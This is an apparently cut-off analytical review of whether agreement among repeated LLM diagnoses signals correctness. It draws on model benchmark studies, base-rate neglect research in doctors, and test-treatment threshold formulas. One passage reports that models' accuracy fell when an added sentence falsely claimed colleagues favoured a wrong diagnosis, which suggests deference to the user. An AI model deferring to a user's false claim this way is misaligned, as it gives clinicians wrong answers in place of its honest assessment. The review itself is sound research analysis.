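A hospital that relied on agreement would need to know how often unanimous answers are wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) measured this in a system that samples eight answers to each multiple-choice question. If the answers differ, the system looks up medical texts and answers again, for up to eight rounds. The table gives the first-round results for their main model, Qwen3-8B.

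| Question set | Questions with eight matching answers | Matching answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. Unanimity was still informative, because 58.2% of answers were wrong when the system took until the fourth round to agree. Across the first three question sets, first-round agreement had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.70, similar to the other studies' results. On MedXpertQA, Qwen3-8B was only slightly more accurate than guessing, yet it gave eight matching answers to more than a quarter of the questions.

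Agreement measured at the end of this process is almost useless as a confidence signal. The system stops as soon as all eight answers match, so nearly every final answer has an agreement score of 1, and the AUROC falls to about 0.51. The prompt for the later rounds also includes an instruction to reduce the entropy of the answers, which encourages agreement whether or not the answers are right.

These rates come from a small model and shouldn't be applied to the best current ones. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of the same size trained for medical reasoning, was wrong on only 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers. No one appears to have published a unanimous-error rate for a frontier model on medical cases, but we can estimate an upper limit from a recent study that reports both accuracy and agreement.

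In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) gave eight models 400 real cases from a Shanghai hospital, each rewritten in six styles of speech. Each model diagnosed every version three times at temperature 0. GPT-6.2 Astra gave the same leading diagnosis all three times in 95.1% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 in 93.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon in 92.0%. On the Chinese versions, their lowest accuracy for any style was 97.9%, 97.5% and 96.7%, respectively. Even if every error had occurred in all three runs, only about 2% to 4% of the unanimous diagnoses would have been wrong.

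That limit applies to easy cases. Xia included only complete records with a definite diagnosis, covering 35 common conditions, so favouring common illnesses would cause little loss of accuracy. Strangely, the agreement rate for all eight models is also close to the cube of the accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy of about 98.5%, for example, gives 95.6%, and the small Gemma 3 4B's accuracy of about 64.4% gives 26.7%, compared with a reported 27.3%. We would expect this if mistakes were independent across runs and almost never repeated. At temperature 0, models usually do repeat their mistakes, so the figures need replication before anyone relies on them.

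Evidence from outside medicine shows how much the error rate depends on difficulty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At least 80% of the answers matched in 77% of the results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results, only slightly less than the 52% across all results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had the same problem, but at high agreement it was wrong less often when it wrote out its reasoning (28%) than when it answered directly (39%).

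Unanimous answers are wrong much less often on easier questions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the admission exam for US law schools, sampling five answers per question. On a set of 1,037 questions, GPT-5 was unanimous 92.8% of the time and its majority answer was right 99.0% of the time, so at most about 1% of its unanimous answers were wrong. But when the leading models did make a mistake, they typically made it in all five samples, so checking for agreement would not have caught those errors.

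Asking a different model may not reveal the error either. *ClinEdge* (2026) collected 32 unusual cases from real patients, many involving X-rays, and gave them to seven AI systems. On nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. The benchmark was designed to find cases where AI fails, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary practice.

The chance that a unanimous answer is right therefore depends on the model and the mix of patients, so a hospital would have to measure it on its own cases with known diagnoses.

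### Other meanings of consistency

Several studies measure something other than agreement between repeated answers to one question, though they seem to show that consistency is misleading. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) come closest to the usual definition in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They ran each question 15 times but changed the patient's age between runs by up to ten days, a medically irrelevant amount. They used temperature 0 where possible, so these small changes provided most of the variation.

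The test's 100 questions are designed to mislead a model that follows familiar patterns. In one, a patient who has no brain takes a blood thinner. Medical text often links blood thinners to brain bleeds, but this patient can't have one. About half the questions include an option to seek more information. Five doctors averaged 66%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%. The test used models available in December 2024, so later ones may do better.

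The models were overconfident, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A model that always had 95% agreement but was right half the time would score 0.45, while one with 50% agreement and the same accuracy would score 0.25. The finding is good evidence that models can repeat a familiar answer when it doesn't fit the case. This behaviour resembles base-rate overfitting, but Kim and colleagues chose the traps by judgement and did not count how often the familiar patterns occur in training text.

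Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, measured ordinary agreement over ten runs at a temperature of 0.7 and compared it with the quality of the models' explanations. Six models answered 150 MedQA questions and listed the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted the concept as a real cause of the original answer. Only 23.3% of the concepts passed this test, and the share tended to be lower for answers with higher agreement (correlation −0.466).

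Bolla and colleagues conclude that a consistent model may be relying on a stable shortcut. However, consistency and measured faithfulness are linked for a simpler reason. Suppose a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and a second answer in the other 30%. Two runs of the unchanged question will differ 42% of the time, so if the deletion test uses the same sampling settings, deleting an irrelevant word will seem to change the answer in 42% of tests. If the split is 98% to 2%, this happens only about 4% of the time. Inconsistent answers will therefore seem to have more faithful explanations even if the explanations are no better. Bolla and colleagues did not correct for this, for instance by repeating the unchanged question as a control.

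Exam questions also tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. Even if the model used all of them, deleting one may not change the answer because the others are enough. Correct answers scored lower on the deletion test than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398), as we would expect if the questions models answer correctly and consistently have plenty of clues. The negative correlation doesn't show that agreement is a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right.

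In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) define consistency as a model's agreement with its own earlier work. In one test, they asked a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, then to solve the new question. In others, they asked it to write an example of a medical concept and later judge whether the example was valid. They compared ten models' scores on these tests with how often each model reproduced mistakes from a collection that doctors had checked.

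More consistent models made more of these mistakes. After adjusting for accuracy on MedQA, a 0.1 increase in consistency, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect consistency), was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake (p = 0.036). Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept (p = 0.66), so a doctor can't use it to decide which of that model's answers to trust.

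The comparison between models is also fragile because it includes only ten. The link weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one test, which measured whether a model would approve an answer after deliberately giving incomplete reasoning for it. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could do well on such a test and also overlook missing safety advice, but that fault would be different from sampling the same diagnosis too often.

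Other comparisons between models differ on whether the more consistent ones are also more accurate. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, a study of how models read heart tracings, the most accurate model was the least consistent between runs, and the most consistent was the least accurate. In Xia's test, the more accurate models were also more consistent. Overall consistency is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model.

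The choice of what to compare also matters when all the outputs come from one model. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* measured the token-level consistency of GPT-4's output when it diagnosed licensing-exam cases. The scores did not differ significantly between right and wrong diagnoses with four of the five prompts, but correct diagnoses scored higher with the fifth, which asked for intuitive reasoning. An explanation can vary in wording while its diagnosis stays the same, so this result doesn't contradict the studies that compared only the diagnoses.

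### Why the results differ

The results conflict less once we consider how complete the cases were, whether each had one right answer, and how the researchers evaluated the agreement score. Agreement worked best as a confidence signal on exam-style cases with enough detail to settle the diagnosis. When key details are missing, a model can repeat a plausible guess, as several models did for the patient with a throat infection in Abbasian and colleagues' test.

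Missing information can't fully explain the difference between the datasets, because Ren and colleagues cut the MedQA and DDXPlus cases down in the same way, yet agreement still rose with accuracy on MedQA. Part of the difference may come from how the datasets define a correct answer. Each MedQA case has one intended diagnosis, whereas *DDXPlus* (2022) gives each simulated patient one true disease and a differential diagnosis in which that disease isn't always ranked first. A model can therefore consistently give the most probable diagnosis, as it should, and still be marked wrong.

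The choice of score matters most for the fever problem. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model can do well on it while being badly overconfident about vague symptoms. For example, a model might diagnose flu in 200 patients. Half of them report only a fever, and the model's agreement is 90% for each, but only 45 of these 100 have flu. The other half have also had a positive flu test. Agreement is 100% for each of them, and 98 have flu. The AUROC over all 200 patients is 0.83, which would be higher than every result for agreement in the medical studies above, even though agreement exceeds accuracy by 45 percentage points among the patients with only a fever.

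A model with perfect probabilities wouldn't have a better AUROC among the patients with only a fever. It would answer flu in 45% of samples for every one of them, so they would all have the same score and the AUROC would be 0.5. A low AUROC on vague cases therefore doesn't prove base-rate overfitting, and a model can overfit to base rates and still have a high AUROC on mixed cases. Calibration would distinguish the perfect model from an overfit one, because the perfect model's agreement would match its accuracy of 45%.

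The published tests don't quite make this comparison. The earlier study with results favouring agreement measured calibration, but on complete cases. Ren and colleagues used incomplete cases, but measured correlation and ranking rather than calibration. Kim and colleagues found poor calibration on questions that often called for more information, but they wrote those questions to mislead.

In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), models review 750 cases from hospital records to decide, for example, whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. They can answer yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous, so a model that confidently repeats "yes" when the record can't settle the question would be wrong. However, three AI models supplied most of the reference verdicts, by unanimous vote in 556 cases and by majority in 183. Clinicians directly decided only the 11 cases in which all three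 differed. If those three models shared an error, the benchmark could count it as correct.

A more direct test would sample many diagnoses for each DDXPlus patient and compare their frequencies with the probabilities in the reference differential. It could also reveal the symptoms a few at a time and check whether the model's answers were more concentrated than those probabilities, and whether it chose common diseases too often. A brief literature search found no such study. The reference probabilities come from a simulation, so the test would show whether a model is too consistent by the simulation's rules, but not how common each disease is in a particular clinic.

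A panel of doctors could instead estimate the probabilities for real patients. We know of no study that has compared the spread of a model's sampled diagnoses with such a panel's estimates. The panel's estimates would need checking against final diagnoses, because doctors can be badly wrong too. When Rodman and colleagues compared clinicians with GPT-4, the clinicians typically gave pneumonia far too high a probability.

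## Base-rate neglect in doctors and the model's error compared

Doctors often misjudge probabilities, partly because of base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common a condition is. Psychologists have studied this error for more than fifty years. A model could make both this error and base-rate overfitting, even though they seem like opposites, because they tend to occur with different kinds of evidence.

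### Engineers and lawyers

The classic experiments tested students and other volunteers rather than doctors. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, told 171 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 100 professionals. One group heard that the 100 included 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and the other heard the reverse. Everyone read the same five descriptions, supposedly picked at random, and estimated the probability that each person described was an engineer.

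By Bayes' rule, the odds that a description belongs to an engineer should be 5.44 times as high in the second group as in the first (70/30 divided by 30/70). If the first group put the chance at 50%, the second should have put it at 84%. The first group's estimates averaged 50% and the second's averaged 55%.

People used the base rates correctly when they had no description of the person, but ignored them when given an uninformative one. Without a description, the two groups answered 30% and 70%, as they should have. Kahneman and Tversky also gave them a description of a man called Dick that contained no clue to his profession. The correct answers were still 30% and 70%, but the median answer in both groups was 50%.

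Kahneman and Tversky attribute this to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how typical it looks. In another test, 114 psychology graduate students ranked nine fields of study by how likely an orderly, unsociable student called Tom W. was to be in each. Their ranking correlated at 0.97 with how closely he resembled a typical student in each field, and at −0.65 with the field's estimated size. More than 95% thought he was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities and education, which a separate group estimated had about three times as many students.

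For the invented feverish patient, fever was equally likely with every illness, so it is as uninformative as the description of Dick. Someone who reasoned about the fever as Kahneman and Tversky's volunteers reasoned about Dick would call flu, a cold and pneumonia about equally probable. Ren and colleagues say a model should give this same answer, so their ideal is itself base-rate neglect.

### The mammogram problem

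The best-known medical example comes from *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine* (Eddy, 1982), which examined how doctors use a mammogram when deciding whether to biopsy a breast mass. *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) adapted the problem to routine screening. In this version, 1% of the women have breast cancer, and the mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. The task is to estimate the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

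Out of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the other 990, about 95 also test positive. The probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer is therefore 8 ÷ (8 + 95), or 7.8%. The odds form gives the same answer. The base-rate odds are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.096, or 8.3. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.084, which is a probability of 7.8%.

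Gigerenzer and Hoffrage report that 95 of 100 doctors in Eddy's study put the probability between 70% and 80%. The doctors were given all three figures, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Helping Physicians Understand Screening Tests Will Improve Health Care*.

A doctor who ignored the base rate, treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely before the test, would reach 89%. The doctors' figures are closer to 80%, the share of women with cancer who test positive. The doctors may have confused that figure with the share of women with positive tests who have cancer, a mistake known as the inverse fallacy. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) describes the two errors as intertwined. Both make a positive test for a rare disease look far more conclusive than it is.

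Other groups of doctors have done no better. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage cite a 1978 study by Casscells and colleagues in which staff at Harvard Medical School had great difficulty with a similar problem. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 US primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, how likely it is that a person who tests positive has a disease that affects one person in 1,000. The test detects every case but is positive for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people it would give one true positive and about 50 false ones, so the correct answer is 2%. The median answer was 95%.

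Hefter and colleagues also measured how sure 30 doctors and 56 students were of their mistakes on eight such problems. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of the answers were wrong. The researchers scored each answer from −4 (wrong and very certain) to +4 (right and very certain). The doctors averaged −0.55, which was not significantly better than the students' −0.83. The 19 specialists and senior doctors averaged −0.15 and the 11 junior doctors averaged −1.24, so experience may help, but these groups were small.

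### How general is the neglect?

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that these problems are hard mainly because they use percentages, and that they become easier with natural frequencies, which are counts of people such as the 8 and 95 above. The two formats are mathematically equivalent, but calculating with counts takes fewer steps. With natural frequencies, people without statistical training reasoned correctly in up to half of the problems. In *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*, the format raised doctors' correct answers from 10% to 46%. Hefter and colleagues note that the benefit depends on a person's education and skill with numbers.

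Gigerenzer and Hoffrage add that ignoring the base rate can be rational. They imagine an experienced doctor in a society without books who has seen 8 people with both a symptom and a disease, and 95 with the symptom alone. She can estimate the probability of the disease given the symptom as 8 out of 103 without knowing how common the disease is, because her counts already reflect it. A language model that has learned how often each illness appears in text about fever likewise needs no separate base rate, but its counts come from writing rather than from patients.

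Critics also doubt that people ignore base rates as thoroughly as the early papers implied. The two groups' answers in the engineer–lawyer experiment differed by five percentage points, which was small but statistically significant, yet Tversky and Kahneman later treated them as essentially the same in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988) argue in *Presentation and Content* that people will see the task as revising a probability only if they accept that the descriptions were drawn at random. Koehler's 1996 review concluded that people nearly always use base rates to some extent, which depends on the structure of the task. The evidence therefore better supports the view that people underweight base rates, by an amount that varies with the task, than the view that they ignore them completely.

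### Doctors who start from the wrong base rate

Textbook problems supply the base rate, but a doctor in a clinic has to estimate it. Morgan and colleagues therefore also gave their practitioners four short cases and asked for the probability of disease before a test and after each possible result. The table shows the median answers for a positive result alongside the ranges the researchers derived from published evidence. The "correct update" column gives the result of applying the test's published likelihood ratio to the practitioners' own estimate before the test. All figures are percentages.

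| Case and test | Before: evidence | Before: practitioners | After: correct update | After: practitioners | After: evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 25–42 | 80 | 91 | 95 | 46–65 |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 0.2–0.3 | 5 | 41–63 | 50 | 3–9 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, stress test | 1–4.4 | 10 | 18–23 | 70 | 2–11 |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 0–1 | 20 | 69 | 80 | 0–8.3 |

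In three of the four cases, the practitioners' final estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their starting estimates, but those starting estimates were far too high. The breast cancer case shows this most clearly. The woman had no symptoms or risk factors, so their starting estimate was an estimate of the base rate, and it was about 20 times too high. Morgan and colleagues also attribute most of the error to the estimates made before testing.

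By contrast, a positive stress test for ischaemia, a lack of blood supply to the heart, should have raised the practitioners' estimate from 10% to about 20%, but they answered 70%. This fits base-rate neglect, although they may instead have overrated the test.

Medians can hide individual errors. Morgan and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each practitioner's answers. The median for a positive mammogram was 44, compared with a published range of 13 to 33, so many practitioners overrated that test too. They also gave too little weight to a negative mammogram, which typically left their estimate unchanged.

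The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, 414 family doctors in Istanbul overestimated the probability of disease in all six scenarios. Much of what looks like base-rate neglect in practice may therefore be the use of a wrong base rate. The evidence on text frequency in models also fits this error best.

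### Neglect and overfitting in one formula

A small change to Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition, and each term can then have a weight:

log posterior odds = a × log base-rate odds + b × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the base rate a weight, a, of 1 and the evidence a weight, b, of 1. Base-rate neglect means that a is below 1, and overweighting the base rate means that a is above 1. Sharpening a correct posterior raises a and b together. Someone with a wrong base rate puts the wrong number into the formula, even if both weights are right.

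In the engineer–lawyer experiment, estimates rose from 50% to 55% when the odds should have risen 5.44-fold, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.12 on the base rate. The table applies that weight to the invented feverish patient, whose correct probability of flu is 0.45. As before, the added chest pain is six times as likely with pneumonia as with anything else. The last two rows repeat the earlier examples of overweighting and sharpening.

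| Reasoning | Flu, fever only | Pneumonia, fever only | Flu, fever and chest pain | Pneumonia, fever and chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (a = 1, b = 1) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Neglect (a = 0.12, b = 1) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| Overweighting (a = 2, b = 1) | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Sharpening (a = 2, b = 2) | 0.62 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

When fever is the only symptom, base-rate neglect spreads the probability too evenly across diagnoses, so a model with this fault would vary its diagnosis too much across repeated runs. Overweighting base rates or sharpening the probabilities would make its diagnoses too consistent. But if the patient also has chest pain, neglect and sharpening both overstate the probability of pneumonia, so a single case with such an informative symptom can't distinguish them.

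When a patient tests positive for a rare disease, base-rate neglect and sharpening can push the estimate in opposite directions. In the mammogram problem, neglect raises the answer far above the correct 7.8%. Sharpening with the weights on the base rate and the evidence both set to 2 lowers it to 0.7%, because sharpening adds probability to the leading answer, which is "no cancer".

### Closer human relatives

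Doctors also make errors that look more like the model's. *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) defines frequency bias as a clinician's tendency to favour a more frequent diagnosis when the evidence is unclear. Base-rate overfitting is almost exactly the same tendency in a model.

Availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, is a possible cause of this bias. Course notes from the University of California, San Francisco list it with representativeness as a source of biased disease estimates. The two habits can have opposite effects. Representativeness can lead a doctor to overestimate the probability of a rare disease because the patient resembles a typical case of it, whereas availability can lead a doctor who has just seen many patients with flu to diagnose it too readily.

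Text frequency could affect a model in much the same way. But a doctor's sense of what is common can change after a week of unusual patients, while a model's learned frequencies stay fixed until developers train it again. Information in the prompt can still influence the model's answer.

Premature closure, which means accepting a diagnosis before properly considering the alternatives, resembles the loss of spread in a model's answers. A doctor may think of flu, find that it fits, stop looking, and record only "flu". *Frequency and predictors of unspecific medical diagnoses in the emergency department* warns that such labels easily mask diagnostic uncertainty. The comparison is limited because a model can list all the alternatives correctly and still give the same one every time, so its answer can hide alternatives that it did not overlook.

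Doctors' confidence predicts such errors better in some studies than in others. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment in which junior doctors' average confidence explained only about 3% of the differences in their average accuracy. The doctors wanted to consult another source in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that was not statistically significant. They did, however, rate the cases they got wrong as more complex. The emergency department study cites four other studies in which doctors' confidence in a case was associated with accuracy.

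### Many doctors and many samples

Asking one model the same question many times is more like asking one doctor repeatedly than like asking many doctors. Doctors have different training and have seen different patients, so their mistakes differ to some extent. A model's answers all draw on the same training, so they can share the same mistakes.

*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* put Morgan and colleagues' cases to GPT-4 100 times each. For the man with a possible urinary infection, the middle half of the clinicians' estimates before testing ran from 10% to 50%, while GPT-4's ran from 20% to 30%. After a positive culture, the ranges were 30% to 95% for the clinicians and 90% to 95% for GPT-4. The correct probability was at most 1% before the test and about 8% after it. An observer would at least have seen from the clinicians' disagreement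 that the case was open to question, but GPT-4's consistent estimates gave no sign of that.

GPT-4's narrow spread also made it look better on average. Before the urine test, its median estimate was further from the truth than the clinicians' (26% against 20%), but its average error was smaller (26 percentage points against 32) because a few clinicians gave very high estimates and GPT-4 rarely did.

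Agreement among doctors can mislead too. Nearly all the doctors Eddy asked gave roughly the same wrong answer, and in Morgan and colleagues' survey, residents, senior doctors and nurse practitioners all overestimated the probability of disease. Asking doctors with different training helps only with errors that their training doesn't have in common.

### Do models neglect base rates?

GPT-4 solved the formal problem that most practitioners got wrong, giving a median answer of 2% for the disease that affects one person in 1,000. Its answers to the clinical cases were less consistent. In the table, the "correct update" column again applies the published likelihood ratio to the starting estimate, this time GPT-4's. The next column shows the answer someone would reach by ignoring that estimate and assuming a 50% chance of disease before the test. All figures are percentages.

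| Case | GPT-4 before the test | Correct update after a positive test | Starting estimate ignored | GPT-4 after a positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72 | 87 | 72 | 95 |
| Breast cancer | 1 | 12–25 | 93–97 | 8 |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 3 | 6–8 | 67–73 | 69 |
| Urinary infection | 26 | 76 | 90 | 90 |

The ischaemia case looks like base-rate neglect. GPT-4's starting estimate of 3% was within the published range, but its answer after a positive test was what it would have been if the model had not used that estimate. Sharpening a correct posterior can't explain this, because it would have pushed the probability below 6%. Another possibility is that GPT-4 greatly overestimated how much a positive stress test raises the probability of ischaemia, as the clinicians may have done.

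The urinary infection case is a less clear example of base-rate neglect. The man had bacteria in his urine without an infection, but the question's wording suggested an infection. The researchers think GPT-4's answer probably reflected that wording.

GPT-4's good result on breast cancer may be misleading. Its estimates, 1% before the test and 8% after a positive result, almost exactly match the base rate and answer of the textbook mammogram problem. The woman's actual risk before the test was 0.2% to 0.3%. GPT-4 overestimated that risk and underestimated how informative the test is, and the two errors cancelled out. It may have repeated the textbook numbers, which appear often in text about probability. The study did not test this, but it would be another way for frequency in text to determine a model's answer.

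Other models gave probabilities that reflected neither the base rate nor the patient's condition. The token probabilities that Gao and colleagues measured barely varied between diseases, and they didn't separate patients who had a disease from those who didn't (average AUROC 0.50). The probabilities the models stated in words did no better (0.51).

Those stated probabilities were also unstable. Llama 3 70B had a calibration error of 0.77 for heart failure, which only 11% of the patients had, so it must have greatly overestimated the risk for most of them. Adding each patient's sex to the description cut the error to 0.01. A model using a stable base rate for heart failure should not change its estimates so much. Yet a conventional classifier trained on the model's internal states predicted sepsis nearly as well as one trained on the original records, so those states contained useful information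 that was missing from the model's answers.

### Copying a human experiment

*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, September 2026) tested whether models combine base rates and evidence as people do. The replication gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both long superseded, a task that Cao and colleagues had given to people in 2019. In the task, a man and a woman work at a hospital, and one is a doctor and the other a nurse. The model estimates the probability that the man is the doctor, is told that one of the two recently performed surgery, and estimates again. It also estimates how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, so the researchers can calculate what Bayes' rule implies from the model's own figures.

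Both models' answers were close to those given by Bayes' rule, as people's had been. But in at least 99% of trials, the models estimated that no nurses perform surgery. This makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so the final answer should be 100% whatever the starting estimate that the man was the doctor (the median was 67% for Claude and 73% for GPT-4o). The task therefore shows little about how much base rates affect the models' answers.

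Question order did affect Claude's answers. It gave exactly 100% every time when it first estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, but a median of 95% when that question came last. When a person used the same kind of base rate, the models also rated that person as unfair and unintelligent, even after using one themselves. How a model treats a base rate can evidently depend on the wording and social meaning of a question as well as on the numbers.

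### Giving the model a starting figure

Researchers can test a model's use of prior information more directly by supplying it. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (October 2026), Zeng and Zhang asked models for the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They kept the patient's current data the same but set the earlier risk estimate shown to the model at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26.2 percentage points on average. The shift was 24.5 points in a separate group of patients, for whom the models predicted the need for drugs to support blood pressure.

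If the earlier estimate were a true base rate, independent of the current data, a 26-point change in the answer would usually be too small. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, so with uninformative data the answer should move by the full 80 points. A 26-point change would be right if the current data raised or lowered the odds about 25-fold.

However, the figure in this experiment is an earlier judgment about the same patient, presented to the model as its own. If the current data include all the useful information behind that judgment, the correct shift could be close to zero. Zeng and Zhang treat the 26 points as undue influence, and misleading starting figures did increase the error substantially. The result is better evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial figure, than of neglecting or overweighting a disease's base rate.

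The models did revise their first judgments. Strong signs of worsening breathing raised the estimated risk by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by 26. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and none of the eight models compared had more than 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B was also barely better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator (AUROC 0.55), so a more capable model may update differently.

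Schmidgall and colleagues tested a cruder kind of prior information. They added a sentence to each of 1,273 MedQA questions telling the model that doctors most often diagnose such cases as a particular illness. That illness was always a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 18.2% on average across six models from 2023. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 72.7% to 62.7%, and a short warning about the bias brought it back to 72.0%.

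In a vague case, a doctor should give some weight to a credible report of what colleagues usually find. Exam questions normally contain enough detail to outweigh such a report, so the models relied on it too much. But this may have been deference to the user more than a preference for common diseases, since accuracy fell even further, by 24.9%, when the added sentence was a claim that most colleagues believed the wrong answer.

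None of these experiments gave a model the true rate of a disease in a particular clinic. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2026) came closer. Models were asked to predict deaths in a cardiac unit, with example patients and their outcomes included in the prompt. The examples moved the models' estimates towards the real risks but sometimes made the models overconfident.

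### Both errors in one model

GPT-4 provides the best evidence that one model can make both kinds of error. It seems to have neglected a base rate of 3% after a positive stress test, yet a false claim about which diagnosis was most frequent led it away from correct answers on exam questions. Neither result is conclusive, because GPT-4 may instead have overrated the stress test in the first case and deferred to the user who made the claim in the second. GPT-4o, by contrast, updated almost correctly in Vitali and Banaji's task, but when Jang and colleagues asked it to choose among options with stated probabilities, it picked the most probable one every time.

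These results are compatible because a model can go wrong both when it weighs the evidence and when it turns the resulting probabilities into an answer. The two errors can compound. Suppose a model overreacts to a positive stress test and gives ischaemia a probability of 69% when about 7% is correct. If its sampled diagnoses matched that probability, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 would raise the share naming ischaemia to 98%. The answers would be almost unanimous and almost always wrong because the model gave the base rate too little weight.

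High agreement on an uncommon diagnosis may therefore come from neglect, while high agreement on a common one may come from overweighting, sharpening or both. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to test one model on the same patients with both weak and strong evidence. *Bayesian reasoning in residents' preliminary diagnoses* gave junior doctors five deliberately ambiguous cases, because beliefs about prevalence can't influence a diagnosis that the symptoms have already settled. Researchers could adapt this study for models by asking how common each disease is, sampling many diagnoses for each case, and then adding one decisive finding at a time.

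## What hidden alternatives cost in testing and treatment

A doctor makes a diagnosis to decide what to do next, such as sending the patient home, ordering a test or starting treatment. Knowing the most probable illness often isn't enough to make that decision, because a less probable one may be far more dangerous. A model can name the most probable illness every time and still lead to a bad decision if its answers leave out an alternative worth testing for.

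### Thresholds for testing and treating

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes how probable a disease must be before a doctor should test for it or treat it. Below a "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above a higher "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

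The calculation is simplest when no test is available. Let p be the probability of the disease, B the benefit of treating a patient who has it, and H the harm of treating a patient who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the point where the two sides are equal:

treatment threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H)

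If the benefit of treatment is ten times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. The doctor should then treat whenever the probability is above that, even if the patient probably doesn't have the disease.

Now suppose a test is available. It is positive in a share s of patients with the disease and a share f of those without it, and the test itself does some harm, T, for example through radiation. If the doctor treats only patients who test positive, testing is better than doing nothing when p × s × B is greater than (1 − p) × f × H + T. Solving for p gives:

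testing threshold = (f × H + T) ÷ (s × B + f × H)

With invented values of 100 for B, 10 for H, 1.3 for T, 90% for s and 5% for f, the testing threshold is 1.8 ÷ 90.5, or 2%. The test-treatment threshold, which comes from comparing the test with treating everyone, is 42%.

These thresholds depend on what the patient cares about. If the patient minded the harms of treatment twice as much, the testing threshold would rise to 2.5% and the treatment threshold to 17%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the classic formula can count the same harm twice when a disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a recurrent blood clot. They note that doctors have not used the model widely, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from the probabilities at which doctors treat.

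### A patient with chest pain

Suppose a patient has chest pain, and the true posterior is 90% for muscle strain, 4% for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs, which can be fatal) and 6% for other causes. "Muscle strain" is the best single answer, but 4% is above the testing threshold of 2%, so the doctor should test for an embolism.

The table shows the net benefit of each choice per 1,000 similar patients, calculated from the same invented values. The net benefit includes only the effects of testing and treating for embolism.

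| Probability of embolism | Neither test nor treat | Test, then treat if positive | Treat without testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −895 | −8,900 |
| 4% | 0 | 1,820 | −5,600 |
| 50% | 0 | 43,450 | 45,000 |

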